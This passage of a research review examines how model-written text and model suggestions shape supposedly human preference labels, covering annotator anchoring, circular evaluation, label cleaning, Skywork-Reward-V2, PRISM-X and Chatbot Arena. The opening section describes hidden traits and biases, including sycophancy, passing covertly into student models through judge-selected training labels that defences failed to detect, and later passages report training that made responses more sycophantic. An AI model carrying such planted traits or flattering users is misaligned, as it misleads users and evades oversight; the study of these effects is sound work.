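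Preference labels can carry such traits too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge built on the same base model, and told to love a particular animal, determined which list was labelled preferred and which rejected. Training the student on these choices with DPO raised its preference for cats by 5.5 points and for lions by 9.5, though the effect for pandas was weak. The student had written every number itself, so the trait could only have come from the choices. However, the researchers computed those choices from the judge's internal probabilities, picking the lists that the instruction to love the animal made most and least likely. That signal is much more precise than the one a rater gets by asking a chatbot which answer is better.

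Some methods transfer biases between unrelated models. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers selected the existing preference pairs that best matched the choices of a model told to be extremely sycophantic. Training on these pairs made students from several model families more sycophantic, but ordinary copying does not involve such deliberate selection. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment in which a dataset of concise answers transferred biases between model families, and none of the defences tested could reliably detect them. Ordinary sentences can carry hints of meaning that lists of numbers cannot, so transfer through sentences may depend less on a shared base model.

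OpenAssistant trained its models on LLaMA, Pythia and Falcon, none of which shares a base model with ChatGPT. Any ChatGPT answers that volunteers pasted in would therefore have passed on visible habits much more readily than hidden ones. Hidden habits could pass on more easily inside a company, for example if a contractor pasted ChatGPT's answers into training data for a new version of ChatGPT that starts from the same base model.

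## Experiments in which raters see a model's suggestions

Model-written text usually enters "human" datasets by accident or against the rules, but some projects deliberately show raters a model's suggestions to save time or help them notice mistakes. These projects still count the labels as human because the rater makes the final decision. Experiments show that suggestions can change these labels substantially. Whether the labels improve depends largely on whether the question has a right answer.

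### Suggested themes for recorded conversations

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara hired 410 people on Prolific to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from small-group discussions in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes, such as "getting back to normal" and "mistrust or skepticism". Choosing the themes that fit an excerpt takes interpretation, and people labelling the same excerpt often disagreed.

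The control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen. One group saw them listed as "Suggested tags", another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted on the answer form. Each person took part in only one group, and in each group five people labelled each excerpt. The researchers then repeated the plain-list test with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from conversations held in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election. In all, they collected more than 7,000 annotations.

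In the New York experiment, raters who saw suggestions took longer than those who didn't. Unaided raters took 54 seconds per excerpt, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds and those who saw Llama's took 91. Assisted raters may have spent part of the extra time answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on check questions with widely agreed answers.

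The labels changed much more. The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that raters also applied to the New York excerpts.

| Raters who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Raters applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without assistance and to 19 when they saw the plain list. A health department using the assisted labels would rank data among the main reasons for people's vaccine decisions, while the unaided labels would lead it to conclude that few people had mentioned data.

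Some of this movement may be an improvement. A rater who has to consider 20 themes can easily overlook one that fits, then recognise it when a model suggests it. The experiment can't separate such reminders from anchoring, because every suggestion was a theme the model had really chosen. Mixing in deliberately poor suggestions would have shown how often people accept a theme that doesn't fit.

### How suggestions raise a model's score

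Researchers often use human labels to test how well a model does the same task, but the test becomes circular if the raters saw that model's suggestions. For example, GPT-4 first chooses themes for each excerpt, and raters see its choices and adopt many of them. The majority's labels become the answer key, and the researcher compares GPT-4's original choices with it. Matches that exist only because raters followed GPT-4 count as successes, so its score rises even though its answers haven't changed.

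Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are in the key with the share of the key's labels that the model found. Suppose GPT-4 and unaided raters each apply a theme to 20 excerpts, with 8 in common. The F1 score is twice the overlap divided by the total number of labels, or 16/40 = 0.40. If the raters see GPT-4's list and accept 8 of its other 12 suggestions, the overlap becomes 16, the raters' total becomes 28, and the score rises to 32/48 = 0.67.

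In the experiment, GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 against unaided labels to 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's score increased most on "health education and support", from 0.20 to 0.76. The score of 0.20 suggests that GPT-4 and the raters understood this theme differently, and the assisted labels hide that difference.

Circular tests can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-4 and Llama scored almost equally against unaided labels, but GPT-4 would probably score much higher than Llama against labels that raters had made with GPT-4's help. Similarly, if raters saw one assistant's verdicts while labelling preference data, a reward model trained on some of their labels would look accurate on the rest, because the assistant's verdicts influenced both sets.

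### Arguments and swapped choices

Choosing themes differs from choosing between two responses. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns a model's verdicts to raters who are comparing two responses, but two related experiments cover parts of the question.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible an answer to an everyday question was, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). For example, one question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and raters judged the answer "bedroom". Some read an argument by GPT-4o for that answer, that a bedroom is quiet and private, while others read its argument against, that a bedroom is a communal space in many households. The design pushes ratings both up and down, as a good test of anchoring should.

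Raters scored the same answers between 0.6 and 1.1 points higher when they saw an argument in favour than when they saw one against. The arguments contained no new evidence about the situation and only drew attention to circumstances that might apply. Even when raters saw both arguments, answers that the source datasets marked as correct still scored about 0.7 points lower than they had in an earlier study without arguments, though this comparison is less reliable because it is between two separate studies.

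The other experiment used real preference pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between two AI responses and then explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to report 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the response they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

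This differs from accepting a suggestion because the page presented the choice as the participant's own and did not show the two responses side by side. Some participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing. But the result shows that a rater can defend a verdict they were shown but did not make, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the rater made the choice.

If suggestions mostly sway raters on close pairs, they may do more damage than the number of changed labels implies. Wu trained reward models on data with 30% of the labels reversed. Reversing the pairs with the clearest preferences left most of the reward signal intact, while reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. The usual accuracy test may also miss such damage, since accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed a random 10% of labels.

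### Critiques and evidence

The argument for showing raters a model's suggestions is that confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. A rater may miss a bug in a long program but can confirm it once a model points to the right line. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises two early results. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and in 2024 OpenAI's CriticGPT helped people find flaws in model-written code. Both kinds of critique sometimes described problems that did not exist.

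Later work tested which parts of a model's help are useful. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked raters whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. They built a model that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

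The model judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual raters 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the model for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the model's output for the hard sentences. Search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict reached about 85% where the model was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out, and only the group with search results and quotations clearly beat the unaided group overall.

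The benefit of quotations faded with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and the model's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the study's best result, 91.3% accuracy from combining the model with raters who saw quotations. The researchers compared this with the 89.3% from the first round, but combining the model with unaided raters in the later round gave 90.3%.

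DeepMind's wider safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also recommends AI help for raters but warns that a persuasive explanation could lead them to defer every time. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that a model had filled in for tables of emissions data. Those with a less favourable view of AI let fewer mistakes through and were more accurate. The accuracy of the suggestions on the first three screens made no difference to how people treated the next seven, so a few early mistakes may not be enough to make raters wary.

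### Help with questions of taste

A rater can check a critique's claim that a tax explanation omits an exception by looking the exception up, but has nothing to look up when the critique claims that a condolence message sounds cold, and can only share that reaction or not. Jain and colleagues describe human preferences as an area where people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI.

Some of the benefit can still carry over, because preferences often depend on facts that a rater might miss. A rater who learns that a long email includes a stranger's medical notes may change their choice for their own reasons. The AI comparison in *PrivacyAlign* was meant to help raters in this way.

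The available measurements suggest that assistance helps less as judgment becomes more subjective. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (2025), people answered questions about banks' public disclosures. An interactive AI tool raised their agreement with the reference answers from 62.5% to 84.4% on yes-or-no questions. On questions with several categories, which often required subjective judgment, it raised agreement from 29.2% to 40.9%. Even these harder questions had reference answers, whereas there is no reference answer for a preference judgment such as choosing between two poems.

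Without a reference answer, it is hard to tell whether assistance has helped. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people who saw a model's suggestions while labelling ambiguous videos agreed with one another more than unaided people did (0.67 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). The suggestions may have removed careless differences over where a scene ends, or they may have pulled everyone towards the model's reading. Asking raters again a week later without the suggestions wouldn't show which happened, because the suggestions could still be influencing them. Wu cites earlier research in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices.

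### People and models in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a large project in which raters were allowed to use AI assistance. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million to train reward models. More than 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by models.

Before a person saw each pair of responses, models noted the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, which qualities a user would want, and how to judge that pair. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, checked these notes and chose the better response. They could consult search engines and chatbots such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and for programming questions they had a model run the code. The rules prohibited leaving the judgment entirely to a model, and the researchers classed the result as human annotation.

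The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, which implies roughly 100,000 in total, or 0.4% of the pairs in the final dataset. Models extended these labels to the rest. The researchers trained a reward model on model-made labels, tested it against the human ones, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. Several models then labelled the new pairs after reading up to eight similar examples people had judged. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs, and automatic filtering supplied the others.

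The paper's ablations test parts of the method separately. Filtering a sample of pairs with models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering with human annotators raised it by 2.3. Giving the models similar human-labelled examples improved their result by 0.9 points. Taken alone, these results suggest that people mattered most, but a second experiment varied what the annotators had to work with.

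| What annotators used | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the models' notes | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines and chatbots | 74.2 |

Annotators working alone added only 0.4 points. That is within the margin of the comparison, because the sets of pairs used for the different conditions had differed by up to 0.6 points in an earlier check. Most of the gain from human annotation therefore appeared only when people had help from models and search engines, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

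The benchmarks may favour annotators who had that help. Several of them mainly test for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where chatbots and code execution are useful. Another, RMB, takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings, which people then checked. Annotators who consult a related model may match those preferences better without better reflecting what people want.

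The researchers also relabelled their human-verified pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Who made the new labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Showing raters a model's suggestions raised their agreement with the original labels by six points on objective pairs but only one point on subjective pairs. Even that one-point gain is doubtful, because the annotators who made the original labels could also use chatbots. The larger gain from similar examples is also doubtful, because those examples came from the dataset used to measure agreement.

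Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair for which they couldn't tell which response was better, so the data excludes some disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that requiring annotators to follow a guideline for each pair may leave out minority preferences.

### Deleting or flipping disputed labels

Developers can also use a model to clean preference data after people have made their choices. A judge model scores both responses in each pair. If the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one, the developer either deletes the pair or flips the label.

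In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, some labelled by people and some by models. They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset using DPO and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table compares two judges, GPT-4o and a majority vote of six reward models.

| Dataset | No cleaning | GPT-4o, delete | GPT-4o, flip | Six models, delete | Six models, flip |
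|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.11 | 5.77 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.19 | 3.99 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.93 | 5.75 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 5.30 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

With these judges, deleting disputed pairs always worked better than flipping their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels the six models had disputed and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Flipping the label doesn't fix such a pair. Some of the disputed labels were correct, so flipping them introduced errors.

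Flipping worked better in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average score of its best model from 85.8 to 88.6. One likely reason is that the researchers had reserved all the human-labeled pairs for the earlier, supervised stage. In the automatic stage, which covered most of the data, a flip usually replaced one model's label with another's rather than overruling a person.

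Cleaning may have raised scores without bringing the data closer to people's preferences. A reward model scored the responses, and in a second test GPT-4o, which had also served as one of the cleaners, compared the finished assistants. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o's comparisons against human judgments on 50 examples and found significant agreement. They acknowledge that they could not measure how many correct labels each method removed, because they had no true answer for each pair.

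The arithmetic behind cleaning is the same for errors and for dissent. In the tax example, people choose the plain explanation with probability *h* = 0.70 and the judge chooses it with probability *m* = 0.05. If the developer flips every disputed label, all the labels match the judge's verdicts, and support for the plain answer falls to 5%. Nothing then remains of the raters' choices. If the developer deletes the disputed labels, and the judge's verdicts are independent of the raters', the share that favours the plain answer is

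$$\frac{h\,m}{h\,m + (1-h)(1-m)}$$

This gives 0.035/0.32, or 11%. In Bradley-Terry terms, deletion adds the judge's score gap to the human raters' score gap. Even a judge with the same taste as the public would distort the result, turning 70% support into 84%.

On a factual question, deleting the labels that the judge disputes can make the remaining set more accurate. If raters are right 80% of the time, the judge is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the same formula gives a remaining set that is 97% correct. Some of the deleted labels were correct, but the developer loses only data, because every rater was trying to find the same answer. On a question of taste, deletion removes the views of people who disagree with the judge.

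Filtering human labels with a model judge could make a nearly even split look like a consensus. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, 55.2% of the time, while a model judge preferred them 98.3% of the time. If a developer deleted the human labels that judge disagreed with, at least 97% of the remaining labels would favour the reasoning models.

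Several independent labels for each pair would help to distinguish raters' mistakes from the judge's. If one rater in five disagrees with the judge about a date, the rater has probably made a mistake, but if three in five disagree with it about a story, the judge's preference probably differs from most people's. Most cleaning methods can't make this distinction when each pair has only one label. A developer can also filter out raters who contradict themselves, which doesn't depend on a model's preferences. This still changes the results. In the analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues, it moved average harm ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

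*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) suggests using a model's ratings to decide where to collect more human labels. People in that study agreed with one another more when the AI ratings of the two responses clearly differed, so a developer could assign extra raters to the pairs that the AI rated about equally. This keeps the disputed labels, but it would have failed on the stories, where the judge's ratings showed a clear favourite but people were divided.

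## Whether regular chatbot use changes what people want from an assistant

A rater who follows the rules and never uses a chatbot at work may still use one every evening at home. The exposure hypothesis is that regular use changes a person's later judgments, including those made without a model's help. In the mixture formula, this effect changes people's own preferences, *h*, and leaves *e* at zero.

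Nobody seems to have tested the hypothesis directly, by randomly assigning people to different assistants and later having them choose between responses from other models. Shorter experiments show that exposure can change how people judge and what they say they want. Votes on a public website suggest that people have become harder to please, but that their preferences between any two models have changed little.

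### How use could change a preference

Someone who sees headings and bullet points every day may find them easier to read, or may come to see an answer without them as unfinished. A user who has watched a chatbot calculate a tax bill knows that chatbots can do this, and may mark down an answer that only explains the rule. Users may also take a chatbot's answers as the norm and assume, for example, that a careful answer hedges as much as the chatbot does. But people can also tire of what they see repeatedly and come to like it less.

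These mechanisms affect labels differently. If experience makes a rater harder to please in general, both responses' scores fall by the same amount, so the Bradley-Terry gap between them stays the same, and so do the rater's choices. Only a rating out of ten, or a verdict that both responses are bad, would change. But if experience changes how much the rater values a feature that only one response has, the gap changes. If a year of chatbot use added 0.5 to the score of the formatted tax explanation, the gap would shrink from 0.85 to 0.35 and support for the plain one would fall from 70% to 59%.

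### Changed people and changed raters

A developer who compares old labels with new ones could see a similar fall even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose regular chatbot users choose the plain explanation 60% of the time and other people choose it 80% of the time. If the developer recruits different people and the share of raters who are regular users rises from 20% to 70%, the rate at which raters choose the plain explanation falls from 76% to 66%.

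Real groups of raters can differ by much more. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with a graduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred the quality of human writing to that of prompted AI models, with an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference. College-educated general readers preferred the AI writing, with an odds ratio of 1.82. The people who vote on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, have also changed. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the share of the site's prompts in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025.

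A real change in what a person prefers may be an improvement. A user who now prefers answers that name their source, after catching a chatbot inventing a tax rule, has learned something useful, while one who now trusts bulleted answers more, although the bullets add nothing, has picked up a bias. On factual questions, a researcher can tell the two apart by checking whether experienced users choose correct answers more often. No such check exists for questions of taste, and people acquire many ordinary tastes through exposure.

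### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated chatbot responses for the earlier PRISM dataset. They compared the participants' answers from November 2023 with new ones from September 2025.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used language models daily | 5.3% | 32.3% |
| Had never used one | 19.4% | 2.1% |
| Called themselves very familiar with them | 25.3% | 49.4% |
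| Wanted personalised guidance | 42.2% | 49.8% |

In 2023, each participant wrote two to five sentences on how they wanted an AI to behave. When shown their statement again in 2025, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, and 46.8% edited it when given the option. A language model extracted the specific wishes from the statements, and the researchers grouped them by theme. Only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common. Personalisation is now a standard feature of commercial assistants, so this change could come from people knowing that it is possible.

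Stated wishes therefore seem to have changed little while daily use rose sixfold, but showing people their earlier statements makes stability likely, because it gives them a reason to stand by what they wrote. Asking them to write a new statement from scratch would have been a harder test. If everyone who left the text alone counts as unchanged, the rise in the wish for personalised guidance amounts to about 40 people, or one in six of those who made an edit. The average edit changed 121 characters, which is about the length of a sentence, though Kirk and colleagues call it small.

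The panel also has no good comparison group. Three quarters of the participants used chatbots more often than before and only 4.0% used them less, so a change in their preferences could have come from something else that happened in those two years. Most had already tried a chatbot by 2023. The people who chose to return may also have been more interested in AI than those who did not.

People also do not always reward the qualities they say they want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. In the paper's own experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model, including one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer in a separate test, this version ended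 up correct on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. Yet participants in the experiment rated it 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction, on five-point scales. They may have disliked its tone rather than its accuracy, because the instructions affected both.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. Readers tended to prefer scientific passages that a model had revised, especially for clarity, although a group of them expressed generally negative views of AI writing.

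### What the returning raters rewarded

*PRISM-X* also recorded which responses participants chose. Kirk and colleagues trained one copy of a small Llama model on everyone's 2023 ratings and another that also learned each participant's individual tastes. Participants compared these two, without knowing which was which, with the original model and with one that had only a written description of the participant. They chose the individually trained model's first response 31.8% of the time, the jointly trained model's 28.5%, and the original's 22.0%.

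Training on what people rewarded in 2023 therefore still produced responses they preferred in 2025. These blind choices are better evidence than the statements that preferences stayed stable, but mostly for broad preferences, such as a preference for longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, and the trained models' advantage shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for length.

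Training also made responses more sycophantic (flattering and excessively agreeable), more relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) and more specific. On a scale from 1 to 10, graded by a model, the increases were 0.50 for sycophancy, 0.63 for relationship-seeking and 0.46 for specificity. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy added 2.25 points to raters' scores out of 100, each point of relationship-seeking added 1.11 and each point of specificity added 4.88. At those rates, the extra sycophancy would have added about 1.1 points to the trained models' ratings, and the extra specificity about 2.2.

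A feedback loop would also require people who regularly use a flattering or friendly assistant to come to reward those traits more. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) studied a related trait, human-like tone. They scored each text by how much more probability a language model assigned it after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". In all five preference datasets they examined, the preferred responses sounded less human, by 4% in PRISM. Raters' familiarity with language models made no significant difference. This is evidence against a strong effect of exposure on tone preferences, though few of the PRISM raters used chatbots daily in 2023.

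The result seems to conflict with the reward for relationship-seeking in *PRISM-X*. One possible explanation is that the original PRISM models had to keep their responses under 50 words, so a friendly opening left less room for the answer. The *PRISM-X* estimate is for responses of equal length and specificity, so it excludes this tradeoff.

Some smaller studies find differences between new and experienced users. *Mind the Style* (2026) reviews earlier work in which experienced users cared more about efficiency and clarity, while novices responded better to friendly language. In *Substance over Style* (2025), 29.2% of people with moderate or extensive chatbot experience preferred a health coach that gave direct instructions, compared with none of the less experienced people. These percentages fit a sample of 31 in which seven of the 24 experienced users chose this coach and none of the seven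 less experienced users did. If experience made no difference, everyone who chose this coach would still be an experienced user about 13% of the time.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one model, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions.

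For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one. Most people's votes on which answer was better did not change in the same way. In 2024, the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no upward or downward trend.

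This is the pattern to expect if people's general standards rose. Rising standards matter for datasets of absolute ratings, because a developer who pools several years of them may conclude that an old model's answers were better than a new model's when the earlier raters were only easier to please. Pairwise choices are much less affected. But a steady win rate for stronger models is little evidence that style preferences stayed the same. A growing preference for bullet points among voters would have changed the rate only if stronger models consistently used them more or less than weaker ones did.

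The harsher votes came from both returning and new voters. Among identifiers with votes spanning at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month. The identifiers are based on network addresses, so some may cover several people. Newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. They may have formed their standards on other chatbots, or they may have been different kinds of people from the early voters.

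People may also have asked harder questions over time. Controlling for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length lowered the monthly rise only to 1.57 points, and the rise on easy English prompts was 1.30 points. However, the records contain no prompt text, so the questions may have become harder in ways the difficulty labels missed. The records also don't show how much each voter used AI. The models on the site improved at an almost constant rate over these months, so their effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, so any effect of exposure probably builds up slowly.

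### Experiments that vary exposure

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of exposure to an AI from the effect of time passing. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. After answering, people saw an AI's answer, which was "more sad" about 65% of the time, although the correct rate was 50%. Among people's first answers, given before they saw the AI's answer for that set, the share that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% at the start to 61.4% in the last block of trials, about three quarters of the way to the AI's rate.

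So people can absorb a model's bias and apply it to new cases without its help. The effect was smaller when the researchers told participants that the AI was another person, which suggests that participants gave the verdicts more weight when they thought a machine had made them. Interacting with an accurate AI improved people's judgments, so the same process can improve or distort judgment. But the participants saw hundreds of verdicts on a quick visual task with a correct answer, whereas a chatbot user gets few explicit verdicts on what a good response looks like.

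In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a Llama model every weekday for four weeks. They had adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown used to the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the two kinds at any stage.

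People who had talked to the warmer versions ended the month with a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, by 5.8 points. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no significant difference a month later. Repeated exposure therefore made people like the style less but want AI companionship more. The decline in liking suggests that preference data from single conversations overstate how much people will like a friendly assistant after a month. It also counts against the idea that familiarity always makes a style more attractive.

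The trial's main limitation for preference labels is that people rated only the model they had been using. After a month with a warm model, a person may find it less engaging because its jokes have become predictable, but still rate a warm response from another model as they would have before. The trial also can't show whether people would choose differently between two responses side by side.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) surveyed 4,088 Americans about policy proposals. Half of the topics concerned how chatbots should behave, such as how human they should seem and how far they should adapt to each user. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six models, for ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted with a model about travel.

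On the chatbot topics, the average changes in people's views after discussion tended to match those in a 2023 public consultation, where participants read balanced material, questioned experts and debated. The travel group showed no such match. What a model tells people about chatbots can therefore change their views of chatbots in a direction that careful deliberation would support. Just talking to a model for a few minutes did not have this effect, but so short a conversation adds almost nothing to the experience of someone who already uses chatbots. The questions also concerned general rules, and a person can favour a rule against human-like chatbots and still pick the friendlier response.

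People can also learn standards for their own writing from a model. In Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues' *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), 968 people tried to comfort an AI that played someone in distress. Between conversations, an AI coach told some of them to acknowledge feelings, ask for more detail and hold back advice. Of those who had only the coach, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those without coaching. Coached participants mostly used their own words, and only 1.3% of their conversations repeated a full phrase the coach had recommended.

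A contractor who writes model answers could absorb a chatbot's approach in the same way, and a search for copied text would not detect it. The coached participants might also have judged other people's messages differently, but a separate group of 150 people did the judging, so this is unknown. Coaching may affect raters and writers differently, because knowing how to comfort someone and recognising a comforting reply are different skills.

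Expectations can also carry over from one model to another. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), people who first wrote advertisements with help from a Spanish-language model later used AI drafting less in English, although the English model had not changed. Those who started in English later used it more in Spanish. The experiment measured reliance on a tool rather than taste, but it suggests that a rater's experience with one company's chatbot could affect how they approach another's.

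### A direct test

Chen and colleagues propose giving people stronger or weaker AI for matched tasks, then having everyone rate the same saved pairs of answers. Raters would choose the better answer, judge separately whether each was acceptable, and return later for a second round. The assistants should also differ in style so that researchers can test for changes in taste as well as standards. For example, they could recruit people with little chatbot experience and randomly assign each person one of two versions of the same model for three months, one that uses headings and bullet points and one that writes plain paragraphs.

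Before and after those months, participants would rate a fixed set of response pairs from other models, without knowing the source of the responses or having access to a chatbot. Some pairs would present the same content in both formats. If each group's preferences shifted towards its own assistant's format, exposure would have changed what people liked. If both groups called more answers unacceptable but kept making the same choices, their standards would have risen. A third group without an assistant would show whether chatbot use caused the rise. Other pairs would put a factual error in the better-formatted answer, to test whether experience makes people better at noticing errors or more easily impressed by formatting.

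Such a trial would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one group that chooses plain answers 70% of the time and another that chooses them 65% of the time. This assumes that each person rates 40 pairs and that a person's ratings have a correlation of 0.1, so that by the formula for effective numbers the 40 ratings count as about eight independent ones. A bigger difficulty than the trial's size is that researchers can't easily stop participants from using other chatbots. If this outside use halved the difference, each group would need about 670 people, and a trial the size of the four-week one would still be large enough.

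## Choosing among responses that models wrote

A careful, honest rater who has never used a chatbot can still produce labels that depend on a model. Raters only rank the responses they are given, and models write nearly all of those. If none of the responses gives the answer a rater wanted, the rater has to choose a different one.

### What a choice leaves out

Suppose a model writes two secular replies to the grieving user in the Community Alignment study by Zhang and colleagues. Reply A asks about the person who died, and reply B suggests ways of coping. In one town, nobody wants a spiritual reply. In another, 40% of people would choose a spiritual reply over both A and B. If 70% of people in each town prefer A to B, whether or not they want a spiritual reply, the labels from the two towns will be identical and won't show the second town's demand for a spiritual reply.

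More labels would make the 70% estimate more precise, but a million labels from one town would still look just like a million from the other. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the scores of the two responses being compared. Nobody compared the spiritual reply with anything, so any score for it fits the labels equally well.

Believers might also choose differently between the two secular replies. If 80% of them preferred A, support for A in their town would rise to 74%. But support for A could also be 74% in a town without believers, so a developer would have no reason to connect the extra four points with religion.

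A real reward model will still score the spiritual reply, because it can score any text. It has to extrapolate from the replies that raters did compare and from what its base model learned during pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama differ systematically in their values from those built on Gemma, Google's open model family. The differences persisted when the researchers controlled the source and amount of preference data. The choice of base model may therefore determine how a reward model scores kinds of replies that raters never compared. Repeated training on the winning replies doesn't help either, because selection can't add a kind of reply that was missing from the candidates.

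### What people chose in five countries

Zhang and colleagues tested how far this problem extends to ordinary requests. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It selected them to match their countries' populations on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose one of four replies to each.

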